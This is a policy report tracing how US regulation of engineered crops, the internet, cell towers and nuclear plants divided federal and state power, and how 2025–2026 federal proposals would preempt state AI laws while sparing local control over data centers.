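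Developers who used another tool could avoid review. In September 2010 the Scotts Miracle-Gro Company asked APHIS to confirm that its herbicide-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass fell outside the rules because it contained no plant pest components, according to APHIS's *Regulatory Status of Kentucky Bluegrass Genetically Engineered for Herbicide Tolerance* (2011). APHIS agreed in July 2011. It also rejected two advocacy groups' request to regulate the grass as a noxious weed. Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that a plant with no potential to become a pest "can escape regulation entirely", according to The Hagstrom Report's *UCS concerned with APHIS decisions on GE bluegrass*. Scotts employees could then plant the grass at home, without the controlled plots usually required for unapproved crops.

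Five years later, on April 13, 2016, USDA told Yinong Yang of Penn State that it would not regulate his gene-edited mushroom, according to Science News' *Gene-edited mushroom doesn't need regulation, USDA says*. Yang had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to delete a tiny piece of DNA from the common white mushroom so that it would brown more slowly. Patty Lovera of Food and Water Watch, which later campaigned for New York's data center moratorium, took the decision as proof of how weak the rules were, according to EcoWatch's *GMO Mushroom Sidesteps USDA Regulations* (2016). ITIF's *Modified Mushroom "Escapes Regulation"* (2016) mocked the alarm.

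The grass gave more reason for concern than the mushroom. It survives a common weedkiller and spreads by wind-blown pollen, so it could plausibly cause trouble. The mushroom had only a small deletion, and FDA's powers over unsafe food still applied to it. APHIS regulated neither because neither was a plant pest, so the outcome doesn't indicate which one deserved a closer look.

### Europe's different question

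European governments regulated organisms based on how they were made. A 1990 European Community directive covered organisms with genes altered in ways that do not occur naturally through mating or recombination. It required a risk assessment and consent before each release, so the bluegrass and the mushroom would both have needed approval.

In *Designs on Nature* (2005), the science-policy scholar Sheila Jasanoff argues that the United States, Britain and Germany were each regulating something different. American officials saw biotechnology as a stream of new products, while British officials saw it as a new process whose unknown effects justified caution in advance. In Germany, where people remembered what the Nazi state had done with biology, the debate also concerned a whole program of cooperation between the state, science and industry. Jasanoff attributes these differences partly to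 habits of public reasoning. Americans tend to test official claims through lawsuits between rival parties, as Rifkin did, while Germans look for consensus among institutions that represent the main interests.

Media coverage differed as well. Nisbet and Lewenstein (2002) studied how the elite American press covered biotechnology from 1970 to 1999 and found that stories about scientific progress and economic prospects were far more common than stories about ethics. Nisbet and Huge (2006) linked the limited coverage of engineered crops to the technical agencies that handled them, whose decisions rarely made news. Limited coverage could also help keep a subject within such agencies, since officials have little reason to reopen a subject that newspapers ignore.

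By the late 1990s European opponents had a coalition that Americans lacked, in which Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth worked with consumer groups and small farmers. The "mad cow" crisis of 1996 had also destroyed much of the public's trust in official assurances about food. Supermarkets dropped engineered ingredients, and the European Union (EU) approved no new engineered crops between 1998 and 2004. A 2015 law let member countries ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, including land use and social or economic effects. No American agency can ban cultivation on those grounds under the Framework.

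The EU also left a gap in its rules by exempting crops that breeders had altered with radiation or chemicals, which cause random mutations, because those crops had a long record of use. In 2018 its highest court held that newer gene-edited crops did need full review, even when the genetic change was much smaller. In June 2026 the EU adopted streamlined approvals for gene-edited plants, as Davies (2026) reported in *EU passes gene editing regulation*.

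### Neglect or restraint?

The evidence on food mostly favors the Americans. Although Americans had been eating food from engineered crops for two decades, a 2016 review by the National Academies found no substantiated evidence that it was less safe than other food. Stricter rules would have delayed many harmless products.

The older laws did much worse on farms and in the wild. The same review called the spread of herbicide-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem, and heavy reliance on herbicide-tolerant crops had encouraged it. APHIS had little power to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) explains that the agency must stop regulating a crop once it finds that the crop is not a plant pest. In 2013 an appeals court held that heavier herbicide use did not count as plant pest harm. Another Scotts grass, a creeping bentgrass,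 did go through review. It had already escaped from test fields in the Northwest and was growing wild, but APHIS released it from regulation in 2017 because the legal test was still whether it was a plant pest. A county board that reviews an AI data center for noise is similarly limited, since even a good noise review doesn't cover what the computers are used for.

Reforms have mostly reduced review. In 2020 APHIS exempted many plants that developers could have bred conventionally. The Center for Science in the Public Interest complained that most engineered plants would escape oversight, while corn growers welcomed the change. In December 2024 a federal court struck down the rule, partly because APHIS had not analyzed conflicting scientific evidence about the exemption. At least 99 plants had already benefited and kept their status, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020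 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*. The older rules came back into force, and APHIS cleared a blight-tolerant American chestnut under them in September 2026, according to ISAAA's *USDA APHIS Deregulates Engineered American Chestnut for Blight Tolerance* (2026).

USDA may now go further. Its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) states that decades of reviews have revealed no distinct set of risks in engineered plants and microbes, and asks whether APHIS should stop treating them separately. This is a serious argument about plant pests but a weak one about weeds or herbicides, because the reviews measured plant pest risk. In its own *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), the Weed Science Society of America urged APHIS to keep its present oversight until it has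 an equally transparent, science-based replacement.

Other bodies eventually took up the subjects left out at Asilomar. Religious leaders wrote to President Carter in 1980 about altering people, a presidential commission reported on the matter in 1982, and in the mid-1980s NIH's recombinant DNA committee began reviewing proposals for human gene therapy. It refused to consider heritable changes. By then researchers needed the committee's approval for particular trials, so a specific agency had to decide the ethical question on a specific date. The government addressed misuse later. In 1995 an Ohio man with no good reason to have plague bacteria ordered them by mail, and the next year Congress told health officials to control transfers of dangerous pathogens. Stricter controls on who could possess them came only after the anthrax letters of 2001.

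## What happened when older fights took in the internet?

Congress never wrote a general law on genetic engineering, but it passed a major communications law, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, just as Americans were starting to go online. Most of it dealt with competition in local telephone service, cable and broadcasting. The part aimed at the internet came from a long dispute over indecency. By 2000, people who had argued for years about advertising to children, or about coal, had also found reasons to care about the internet.

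### Indecency

Senator James Exon of Nebraska wanted to keep children from seeing sexual material online. His amendment extended a section of federal law on obscene and harassing telephone calls to cover messages sent by any "telecommunications device". A second provision made it a crime to display "patently offensive" material where someone under 18 could see it. Its wording closely followed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) definition of indecency for radio and television. Offenders faced up to two years in prison.

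The Senate adopted the amendment by 84 votes to 16 in June 1995. Committees had held long hearings on the other six titles of the bill but none on the provisions that became the Communications Decency Act, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). After the vote, the Senate Judiciary Committee held one day of hearings on "cyberporn", where Senator Patrick Leahy complained that the Senate had gone in "willy-nilly".

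Some House members thought parents could protect their children with filtering software, and that Exon's vague terms would lead to a flood of lawsuits. They offered a substitute written by Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, but Congress enacted both it and Exon's provision. Under the substitute, now known as Section 230, the law does not treat a website as the publisher of what its users post, and the site can remove material it considers objectionable without losing that protection. Cox and Wyden were responding to a 1995 New York ruling that let a libel suit go ahead against the online service Prodigy, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards.

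Twenty plaintiffs, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Planned Parenthood, sued as soon as President Clinton signed the Act in February 1996. Another 27 soon sued too, including the American Library Association, Microsoft and America Online. Morality in Media and Enough is Enough, which had campaigned against pornography before most people had heard of the web, filed briefs in support of the law. Apart from the technology companies, the two sides were much the same as in earlier fights over books and magazines.

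In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecent messages to minors and the whole of the display provision. Seven justices joined the opinion, and the other two dissented only in part. The government had relied on earlier rulings that allowed limits on indecent broadcasts, but the Court found that the usual reasons for regulating broadcasters, such as the scarcity of frequencies, did not apply to the internet. It also found that the law suppressed a great deal of speech that adults had a right to, and that Congress had not defined "indecent". Borrowing from telephone and broadcasting law had made the Act easier to write, but the government then had to defend it with rulings about broadcasting.

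The Court kept the ban on sending obscene material to minors by cutting the words "or indecent" from the statute. Section 230 survived because nobody in the case had challenged it, and online services had good reason not to. Later in 1997 a federal appeals court read it broadly enough to block a suit against America Online over false and damaging posts that the company had been slow to remove. The provision's sponsors had offered it as an alternative to censorship. It became the main American rule on who is liable for online harm, although Congress had held no hearings on that question either.

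The campaign against online pornography continued after a bad defeat in 1997. In 1998 Congress passed a narrower law, which the courts blocked. In 2000 it passed a law that tied federal funds for libraries to filtering software, which the Supreme Court upheld. In June 2025 the Court also upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check their visitors' ages. The campaigners had organizations that could keep going for the 28 years between the defeat and that ruling.

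### Children's data and everyone else's

In the mid-1990s, children's websites used games and contests to collect visitors' names, addresses and family details. The Center for Media Education, a small Washington group run by Kathryn Montgomery and Jeff Chester, published an exposé in 1996 and complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about a site called KidsCom. The group had already campaigned for better children's television, and other campaigners had been fighting advertisers over children's programs since the late 1960s. The old argument that young children cannot judge a sales pitch applied to web forms with very little change. Snow and colleagues would call this frame bridging.

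In 1998 the FTC surveyed 212 children's sites and found that 89% collected personal information and fewer than one in ten gave parents any control over it. That October Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires a site to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Legislators who want child-safety rules for AI have also started by appealing to sympathy for children.

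Adults got no such law. The FTC had hoped that companies would regulate themselves, but in May 2000 it voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress for a general law on online privacy. Its latest survey had found that only 20% of a random sample of sites that collected personal information met its four standards. These required sites to tell visitors what they collected, offer a choice about its use, let people see their own records and keep the data secure. Congress did not act. In 2001 the new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, said that the agency should enforce existing laws first. General privacy bills failed again in 2022 and 2024.

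Privacy did have advocates, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which was founded in 1994 and was one of the first 20 plaintiffs in the decency case. But it was a small group of specialists with no mass membership, and much of its work at the time concerned encryption and government surveillance. The consumer organizations that supported a privacy law had many other causes. Privacy also came up in the decency case, when HotWired, an online magazine, testified that many members objected to giving a name, an email address and a password to register. The lawyers used this testimony to help show that age checks would drive readers away, and nobody in the case had to decide what HotWired could do with the names.

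General privacy also does badly on the other tests in this reference. People whose data a company sells rarely find out, so there is no obvious victim to bring to a hearing. The FTC could pursue a company that broke its own promises, as it did in 2000 when the bankrupt retailer Toysmart tried to sell a customer list it had promised never to share. A company that had promised nothing was much safer. Congress protected some records, including bank and medical records, which already had their own regulators. It protected video rental records in 1988, soon after a Washington newspaper published a list of films that the Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork had rented. That case had the obvious victim that privacy cases usually lack, since everyone in the Senate knew who Bork was.

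The lack of a large membership group devoted mainly to privacy only partly explains why the general privacy bill failed. The bill would have cost companies far more than the children's law did, and they lobbied hard for self-regulation. The September 11 attacks then turned Congress's attention to security. Still, such a group might have kept the bill alive until the political mood changed, as the groups opposed to pornography did with theirs.

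### "Dig more coal"

In May 1999 Forbes published "Dig More Coal—The PCs Are Coming", by Peter Huber of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, and the energy analyst Mark Mills. They argued that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, that all computing equipment used 13%, and that half of the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. The figures came from *The Internet Begins with Coal*, a report that Mills wrote for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of the Western Fuels Association, which supplies coal to power plants.

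The claim soon reached Congress, where the two parties were fighting over the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that required rich countries to limit greenhouse gases. The Clinton administration had signed the treaty, but the Senate never ratified it. David McIntosh, the Indiana Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on regulation, told Mills that he had called a hearing because some of Mills's data had come up in an earlier one on Kyoto. Paul Ryan opened the hearing on February 2, according to the House Committee on Government Reform's transcript, *Kyoto and the Internet* (2000). He said that the digital economy ran on electricity, that more than half of American electricity came from coal, and that Kyoto "targeted" coal "for extinction". The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group where Mills was a senior fellow, titled its account of the hearing "Kyoto vs. the Net".

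Supporters of the treaty also used the internet in their arguments. Dennis Kucinich, the senior Democrat present, said that online shopping and working from home would save energy, so Congress might have greatly overestimated the cost of Kyoto. Joseph Romm, a former Energy Department official, said that the internet might be one of the best systems ever devised for reducing energy use. Jay Hakes, who ran the department's statistical agency, found neither side convincing enough to change the agency's forecast. He attributed the recent slowdown in carbon emissions mainly to mild weather and an economic slump in Asia, which weakened Romm's case as well as Mills's. Everyone present discussed the internet as something that would either increase or reduce electricity demand.

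Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal laboratory in California, had already checked Mills's arithmetic. Mills had multiplied the number of machines of each kind by their power and hours of use. Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), in *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"*, went through the same categories and replaced Mills's assumptions with measurements where available. The table gives the five largest corrections, in billions of kilowatt-hours a year.

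| Equipment | Mills | Berkeley | Main correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | Each uses about 19 kilowatts with cooling, not 250. |
| Servers for other websites | 52 | 2.1 | Mills treated every website as a separate server and overstated the power of each one. |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Berkeley worked from the electricity used per minute of calls. |
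| Office computers | 44 | 7.2 | A computer and its accessories draw at most 200 watts, not 1,000. |
| Home computers | 31 | 5 | The same, with fewer hours online. |

Together, the corrections cut the internet's estimated share of American electricity from 8% to roughly 1%. Mills told the subcommittee that newer data confirmed one of the disputed figures, 4 million physical servers. Even if he was right, correcting only the power of each server would leave about 10 billion kilowatt-hours in that row, far too little to support the 8% estimate.

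The Berkeley group thought "the internet's share" was a poor question because people also use home computers to write letters or do their accounts. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey, 2000) reports a fuller count, finished that June, of the electricity used by all office, telephone and network equipment. The total was about 3% of American electricity, including the power needed to make the equipment, against Mills's 13%. The EPA paid for the rebuttal, and the administration it belonged to supported Kyoto, so both sides had sponsors with an interest in the result. Unlike Mills's figures, Koomey's rested on metered equipment that anyone could check, and a separate study by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little later supported them.

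The rebuttal did little to stop the 8% figure from spreading. George W. Bush repeated it while campaigning for president in Michigan in September 2000, when he called for more energy production. Parry (2000), in *Bush, Coal & the Internet*, connects the remark to Bush's case for new coal and nuclear plants. Interactive Week found the number in bank reports and in the forecasts of natural gas companies. Koomey, Calwell and colleagues (2002), in *Sorry, Wrong Number*, found that five investment banks had passed on the Forbes figures without mentioning any dispute. The number was also useful to coal's competitors. Their most surprising example is a newspaper advertisement that used the forecast to sell shares in a fund that invested in alternative energy.

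Electricity demand did not follow the forecast. Koomey and colleagues show that the economy grew faster from 1996 to 2000 than in the four years before, while electricity use grew more slowly. In 2010, when computing was forecast to use half of the country's electricity, data centers used about 2%, according to Trellis' *Jonathan Koomey*. National demand barely grew over the next decade. Mills had assumed that power use would rise with spending on equipment, but each new generation of machines did far more work per kilowatt-hour, and the move to large data centers replaced half-idle servers with busier ones. Coal's share of American generation fell from more than 50% in 2000 to just under 17%, as Sen (2026) reports in *Pivot to coal*. Mills nevertheless followed up with *The Cloud Begins with Coal* (2013), which two coal industry groups sponsored.

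This history is a good reason to be careful with forecasts about AI, but it does not justify dismissing the current growth. In 1999 the Berkeley researchers refuted claims of a surge in electricity use. Their laboratory now reports a real surge in data centers. AI chips draw much more power than the servers beside them, and companies keep them busy, so efficiency gains no longer cancel out the growth in computing.

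The new demand is also concentrated. A data center that needs 100 megawatts is built on a particular site and has a public hearing, where neighbors can oppose it. The personal computers of 1999 were spread across millions of desks, and no utility had to build a power line or ask a county for land to serve them. There was no local project to oppose, so the argument stayed in Washington and faded when the Kyoto Protocol did.

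### Cell towers

The 1996 Act did affect one kind of local building dispute. Mobile phone companies needed tens of thousands of new antennas, and many people who lived near the proposed sites feared that the radio waves would make them ill. The Act left most zoning decisions to local governments, but it forbids them to regulate the placement of a tower "on the basis of the environmental effects of radio frequency emissions" if the tower meets the FCC's limits on those emissions. Courts have read "environmental effects" to include effects on health. A local government that refuses a tower must also give its reasons in writing and support them with substantial evidence.

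Residents could still object to a tower's appearance, its effect on house prices or its fit with the neighborhood. In Virginia Beach, the city council rejected two 135-foot towers after residents complained that they would spoil a wooded residential area, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1998. Oyster Bay, New York, lost a similar case the next year because most of the residents who spoke had talked about health. The court set those comments aside and found too little evidence about appearance to support the refusal. The ruling gave later opponents a reason to leave health out of their objections.

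Courts have sometimes stopped cities from getting around the clause by citing property values. In 2003 a federal judge in California ruled that a city could not count a fall in property values caused by buyers' fear of the emissions. It is much harder to tell whether a resident who complains about an ugly tower is really worried about cancer. In Roswell, Georgia, T-Mobile offered to disguise its tower as a pine tree, and residents objected that it would stand well above the real ones. The city refused permission, and the case that followed was not about the tower's safety. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the city because it had given its reasons too late.

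The clause may have done little harm to public health, since most official scientific reviews have found no established danger from emissions below the FCC's limits. But it makes everyone depend on the FCC to keep those limits up to date. The limits date from 1996, and when the FCC decided in 2019 to keep them unchanged, environmental groups sued. In 2021 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the agency had not adequately explained why it disregarded evidence of harms other than cancer, and sent the decision back to it.

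## Why can a state stop a nuclear plant or a data center more easily than it can regulate what runs inside?

A state may refuse a nuclear plant because it would cost too much or overheat a river, but only the federal government may judge whether the reactor is safe. People who feared radiation therefore spent years opposing plants over harm to fish and higher electric bills. Congress later made a similar division for cell towers, letting towns refuse one for its looks but not for its radio waves. Recent federal proposals on AI would also treat data centers separately from the models inside them, but none of these proposals has become law.

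### A closed circle

The federal government kept atomic energy to itself until 1954, when a new Atomic Energy Act let private companies own reactors under license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC also had to promote the industry it licensed. A single Joint Committee on Atomic Energy handled nearly all nuclear legislation for both chambers of Congress, and officials outside the AEC and the committee had little say. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for an accident to $560 million, because private insurers would cover only a fraction of the damage from a catastrophe.

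*Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) measured how the circle broke open by coding magazine article titles and congressional hearings on nuclear power as good or bad news for the industry. Coverage in the 1950s was mostly favorable. In the late 1960s it grew and turned critical, and hearings then multiplied and spread to committees with no stake in the program. Congress split up the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1977 it stripped the Joint Committee of its power.

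Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but canceled every one they ordered after that year. New orders stopped in 1978, so the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cannot have caused the collapse. Money explains much of it, because growth in electricity demand fell sharply after the 1973 oil embargo and interest rates rose. Utilities canceled coal plants too. Baumgartner and Jones's data show the order of events better than they show how much the politics mattered.

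In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), Gamson and Modigliani studied the arguments themselves. They compared polls with television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated columns around major events from 1945 to the Chernobyl accident of 1986. At first nearly all the coverage treated nuclear power as progress, and the national media paid little attention when a reactor near Detroit partly melted in 1966. Later coverage included several rival stories. In one, companies and regulators put profits ahead of the public. In another, which Gamson and Modigliani called "runaway", people had let loose a technology they could no longer control. Most Americans polled in the 1970s supported building more plants, but by the early 1980s most did not. Gamson and Modigliani did not argue that the coverage had caused the change.

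The story of nuclear power as a runaway technology closely resembles the present fear of losing control of AI. It was prominent in the press, especially in cartoons, but a state legislature could not use it as grounds to stop a reactor.

### Hot water, environmental review and rates

A nuclear plant turns only about a third of its heat into electricity and discards the rest, often into a river, lake or bay, where the warm water can harm fish. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) told people who complained about this that it could consider only radiation. New Hampshire took the AEC to court over the Vermont Yankee plant, planned for a site just across the Connecticut River, and in 1969 a federal appeals court agreed with the AEC that it had no power to regulate the heat.

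No agency had authority to act on complaints about the water a plant discharged until Congress passed a law in 1970. It required anyone seeking a federal license to get a certificate from the state that the plant's discharges would meet water standards. This gave states something close to a veto over nuclear plants, as long as their objection concerned water. Opponents could also win without a veto. At Cayuga Lake in New York, Cornell scientists and residents objected to the hot water a planned reactor would discharge, and in 1969 the utility postponed the reactor, which it never built.

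Environmental review gave opponents another way to challenge plants. The National Environmental Policy Act had just taken effect, and the AEC interpreted it narrowly. Its staff wrote environmental reports, but its licensing boards did not have to consider them unless somebody at the hearing raised the subject. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, who worried about it releasing heated water into Chesapeake Bay, sued. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. AEC* (1971), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the commission had to weigh environmental harm at every important stage of its decision, even if no one raised the issue. The AEC did not appeal and had to redo its reviews, which held up licenses across the country for more than a year. The Calvert Cliffs plant opened in 1975.

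State utility commissions gave opponents a third way to stop a plant, because they decide whether a utility needs it and when customers start paying for it. In 1976 Missouri voters prohibited utilities from charging for a power plant before it produced electricity. The company building Missouri's Callaway plant later canceled the second of its two reactors. New Hampshire passed a similar law in 1979, during the long fight over the Seabrook plant, and Seabrook's main owner went bankrupt in 1988. Ratepayers could support such a law without any opinion about radiation, so these campaigns could draw far more people than an antinuclear group could on its own.

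### What the courts let states do

Congress can displace state law by saying so outright. A court may also find a state law displaced because Congress meant to leave no room for the states on that subject, which lawyers call occupying the field, or because the state law conflicts with a federal one. The nuclear cases are mostly about how far the federal field extends.

Congress had defined part of the boundary between federal and state power in 1959, when it amended the Atomic Energy Act to let states take over the regulation of some radioactive materials. The Atomic Energy Commission kept control of reactors, but the amendment preserved states' power to regulate nuclear activities "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". A state's authority to act could therefore depend on its reasons, which became a central issue in much of the later litigation.

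Minnesota was the first state to test the limits of its authority, when its pollution agency gave the Monticello plant, on the Mississippi upstream of Minneapolis, a permit that allowed far less radioactive waste than the AEC did. The utility sued. In *Northern States Power Co. v. Minnesota* (1971), a federal appeals court held that only the federal government could regulate radioactive releases from a reactor, so even a stricter state limit was invalid. The Supreme Court affirmed the ruling the next year without an opinion. In 1977, Congress loosened the rule slightly by letting states limit radioactive air pollution.

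In June 1976, days before Californians were due to vote on a much tougher ballot measure, the state legislature passed laws that stopped the state from approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their waste. Voters then rejected the ballot measure by about two to one. Two utilities sued over the laws, arguing that everyone knew nuclear waste was a safety problem, so California was in effect regulating safety.

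In *Pacific Gas and Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the halt, in three steps:

1. The federal government controls the nuclear safety of a plant, while states keep their traditional power over the need for electricity, the type of plant, land use and rates. The Court wrote that a halt "grounded in safety concerns falls squarely within the prohibited field".
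2. California had offered another reason. A legislative committee had reported that a plant with nowhere to send its spent fuel might have to shut down, leaving customers with a large bill. The Court accepted this economic purpose and declined to search for a hidden one. Legislators vote for the same bill for many reasons, and a state could reach the same result by refusing plants one at a time as too expensive.
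3. The halt did not conflict with federal law. Congress wanted to promote nuclear power, but not "at all costs", and a federal license permits a utility to build without obliging it to.

California's halt was still in force more than 40 years later. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens in a separate opinion, would have gone further and let states ban new plants even over safety fears.

State law could also apply inside a nuclear site after something had gone wrong. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court let an Oklahoma jury award punitive damages against a company for contaminating a worker with plutonium, although the state could not have set the company's safety rules. Congress had assumed that injured people could still sue under state law.

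In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Supreme Court considered whether a court may look behind a state's stated purpose. A company wanted to mine a huge uranium deposit in southern Virginia, but the state had banned uranium mining. The company argued that the state's real fear was radiation from processing the ore and storing the waste, which federal law covers. Virginia won by six votes to three because federal law does not regulate mining on private land. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three justices, warned against searching for legislators' motives. Three others agreed only that motive did not matter for an activity that federal law does not regulate. The dissenters said that a state may not use its power over one activity to control another that Congress has reserved. The Court had no majority on motive, so a state that bans reactors still has good reason to keep safety out of its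 official explanation.

### Another word for safety

Opponents therefore needed an economic or environmental case, and they needed to write it down early. Vermont's legislature did this badly. In 2006 it gave itself the power to decide whether Vermont Yankee could run past 2012, and in 2010 its Senate voted to close the plant. The owner sued and presented recordings of committee meetings in which legislators were repeatedly told that they could not regulate nuclear safety, and one suggested finding another word for it. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down the laws because their main purpose was radiological safety. The plant closed at the end of 2014 anyway, largely because natural gas had become cheap.

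A state can lose in court even when it has prepared an economic argument. In 2023 New York banned discharges of radioactive water into the Hudson River from the closed Indian Point plant, and defended the ban as a way to protect the local economy. A federal judge struck down the ban in 2025.

A careful opponent would learn from these cases to talk about waste costs and water temperature even when the real worry is cancer. That makes it hard to tell from a hearing record how many people hold each view. It also favors groups that can afford economists and lawyers, since a resident who simply says "I'm afraid of it" may damage the opponents' case.

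But radiation safety remained a political issue. States could not base their decisions on it, but a federal agency was responsible for it and could act, however reluctantly. Members of the public could take part in federal licensing hearings. In 1972 and 1973 the Union of Concerned Scientists and its allies used long AEC hearings on emergency cooling to question the commission's own engineers, some of whom had doubts about the systems. After Three Mile Island the NRC required many costly changes.

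### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

The first big attempt to displace state AI laws came close to covering data centers too. On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems. The bill did not mention data centers, but it defined an AI system to include any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that operates even partly by using AI. It also exempted laws that streamline permitting and zoning in a way that helps people adopt AI.

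Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability* argues that the ban would have covered rules aimed at data centers, because data centers contain AI hardware and the exception for zoning would otherwise make little sense. The National Conference of State Legislatures had given the same warning in a letter to the House committee. The argument is plausible, but the group is partisan, was writing about Republican candidates, and is more certain than the ban's text justifies. The exception also covered "routing", so its drafters may have had driverless vehicles in mind. A noise or zoning rule that treated all large buildings alike would probably have survived, but a special tax or electricity rate for AI data centers would have been much more likely to be blocked.

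The Senate removed the ban on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a later effort to put a similar rule into the annual defense bill failed after objections from both parties.

### What the order and the framework spare

President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), relies on lawsuits and funding conditions because an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. The order also asked the FCC to consider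 a national disclosure standard for AI models and the FTC to explain when existing federal law overrides state rules that require models to alter truthful output.

The order mentions data centers only in Section 8, which tells White House advisers to draft a law for Congress. The draft may not propose displacing lawful state rules on child safety, on the state's own use of AI, or on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms". The last phrase would allow a general permitting law that also covers data centers. The exemption limits only the recommendation to Congress, and nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a state data center law if it counts as an AI law.

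In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". The proposal would bar states from regulating AI development or penalizing a developer for others' unlawful use of its model. States could keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, their rules for their own use of AI, and their zoning power over where AI infrastructure goes. Lawfare called the zoning exemption arguably the most notable one, because of local resistance to data centers.

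The wording is narrower than the order's. It protects state decisions on "placement" but does not mention water reporting, data center taxes or special electricity rates. Laws on these subjects would probably survive because they do not regulate AI development in any ordinary sense, but a developer could argue that a tax on computing burdens AI. A statewide pause like New York's is also harder to describe as a decision about placement than a county's refusal of one site.

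Elsewhere, the framework asks Congress to speed up federal permits so that developers can generate their own power, to make sure that new data centers do not raise household electric bills, and not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. The Atomic Energy Act took the regulation of reactor safety away from the states and gave it to a commission that could refuse a license. The framework would also take the regulation of AI development away from the states, but would leave it to industry standards and existing agencies, none of which licenses AI models.

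### What the bills would displace

The main House proposals of 2026 do more to fill that gap. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a Great American AI Act. The draft would have preempted state laws on model development for three years while leaving states free to regulate use and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about dangerous AI.

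On July 23 the two introduced a more precise bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside body to assess them. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident in which a model helps build a weapon, commits a serious crime on its own or escapes its developer's control, causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of this kind, and disobeying the order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day.

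Section 9 bars states and localities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and reports of safety incidents. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the use of AI systems, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the state laws the clause targets.

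Section 9 does not mention data centers, and none of its three areas concerns a building's size, water, noise or power. For example, if a county let an AI developer build only on the condition that an outside auditor tested the developer's models for dangerous abilities, Section 9 would void that condition. The county could still refuse the building because of its generators.

The clause also seems to leave a gap for outright bans. If a state prohibited some dangerous kind of model without requiring a report or an audit, the ban would not clearly fall under any of the three headings. A developer challenging it would have to argue that it conflicted with the rest of the federal law, which was the weaker of the utilities' two arguments in the California nuclear case.

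Obernolte and Trahan defend a single standard mainly on practical grounds. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), they say that developers need clear rules and should not face a patchwork. This argument is reasonable for models, since a company releases the same one everywhere, but it hardly applies to data centers, which differ from site to site. The bill went to committee the day they introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

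Senators have also proposed displacing state AI rules. Sen. Blackburn's office describes a bill that would displace state rules on how developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, manage catastrophic risk. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had led the vote against the ten-year ban, so her bill suggests that not all the senators who rejected the ban opposed displacing state law in general. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

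Republicans who voted for the 2025 ban have meanwhile begun to promise local control. In August 2026 one of them, Tom Barrett of Michigan, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026). It would bar the federal government from overriding state or local power over the zoning, siting and permitting of data centers, except on federally owned land. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10119* (2026) lists the bill as referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which also has the FRONTIER Act.

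| Proposal | State laws it would displace | State power over data centers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House ban, May 2025 (removed by the Senate) | Most laws specific to AI, for ten years | Not mentioned; at risk under a broad definition of "AI system" |
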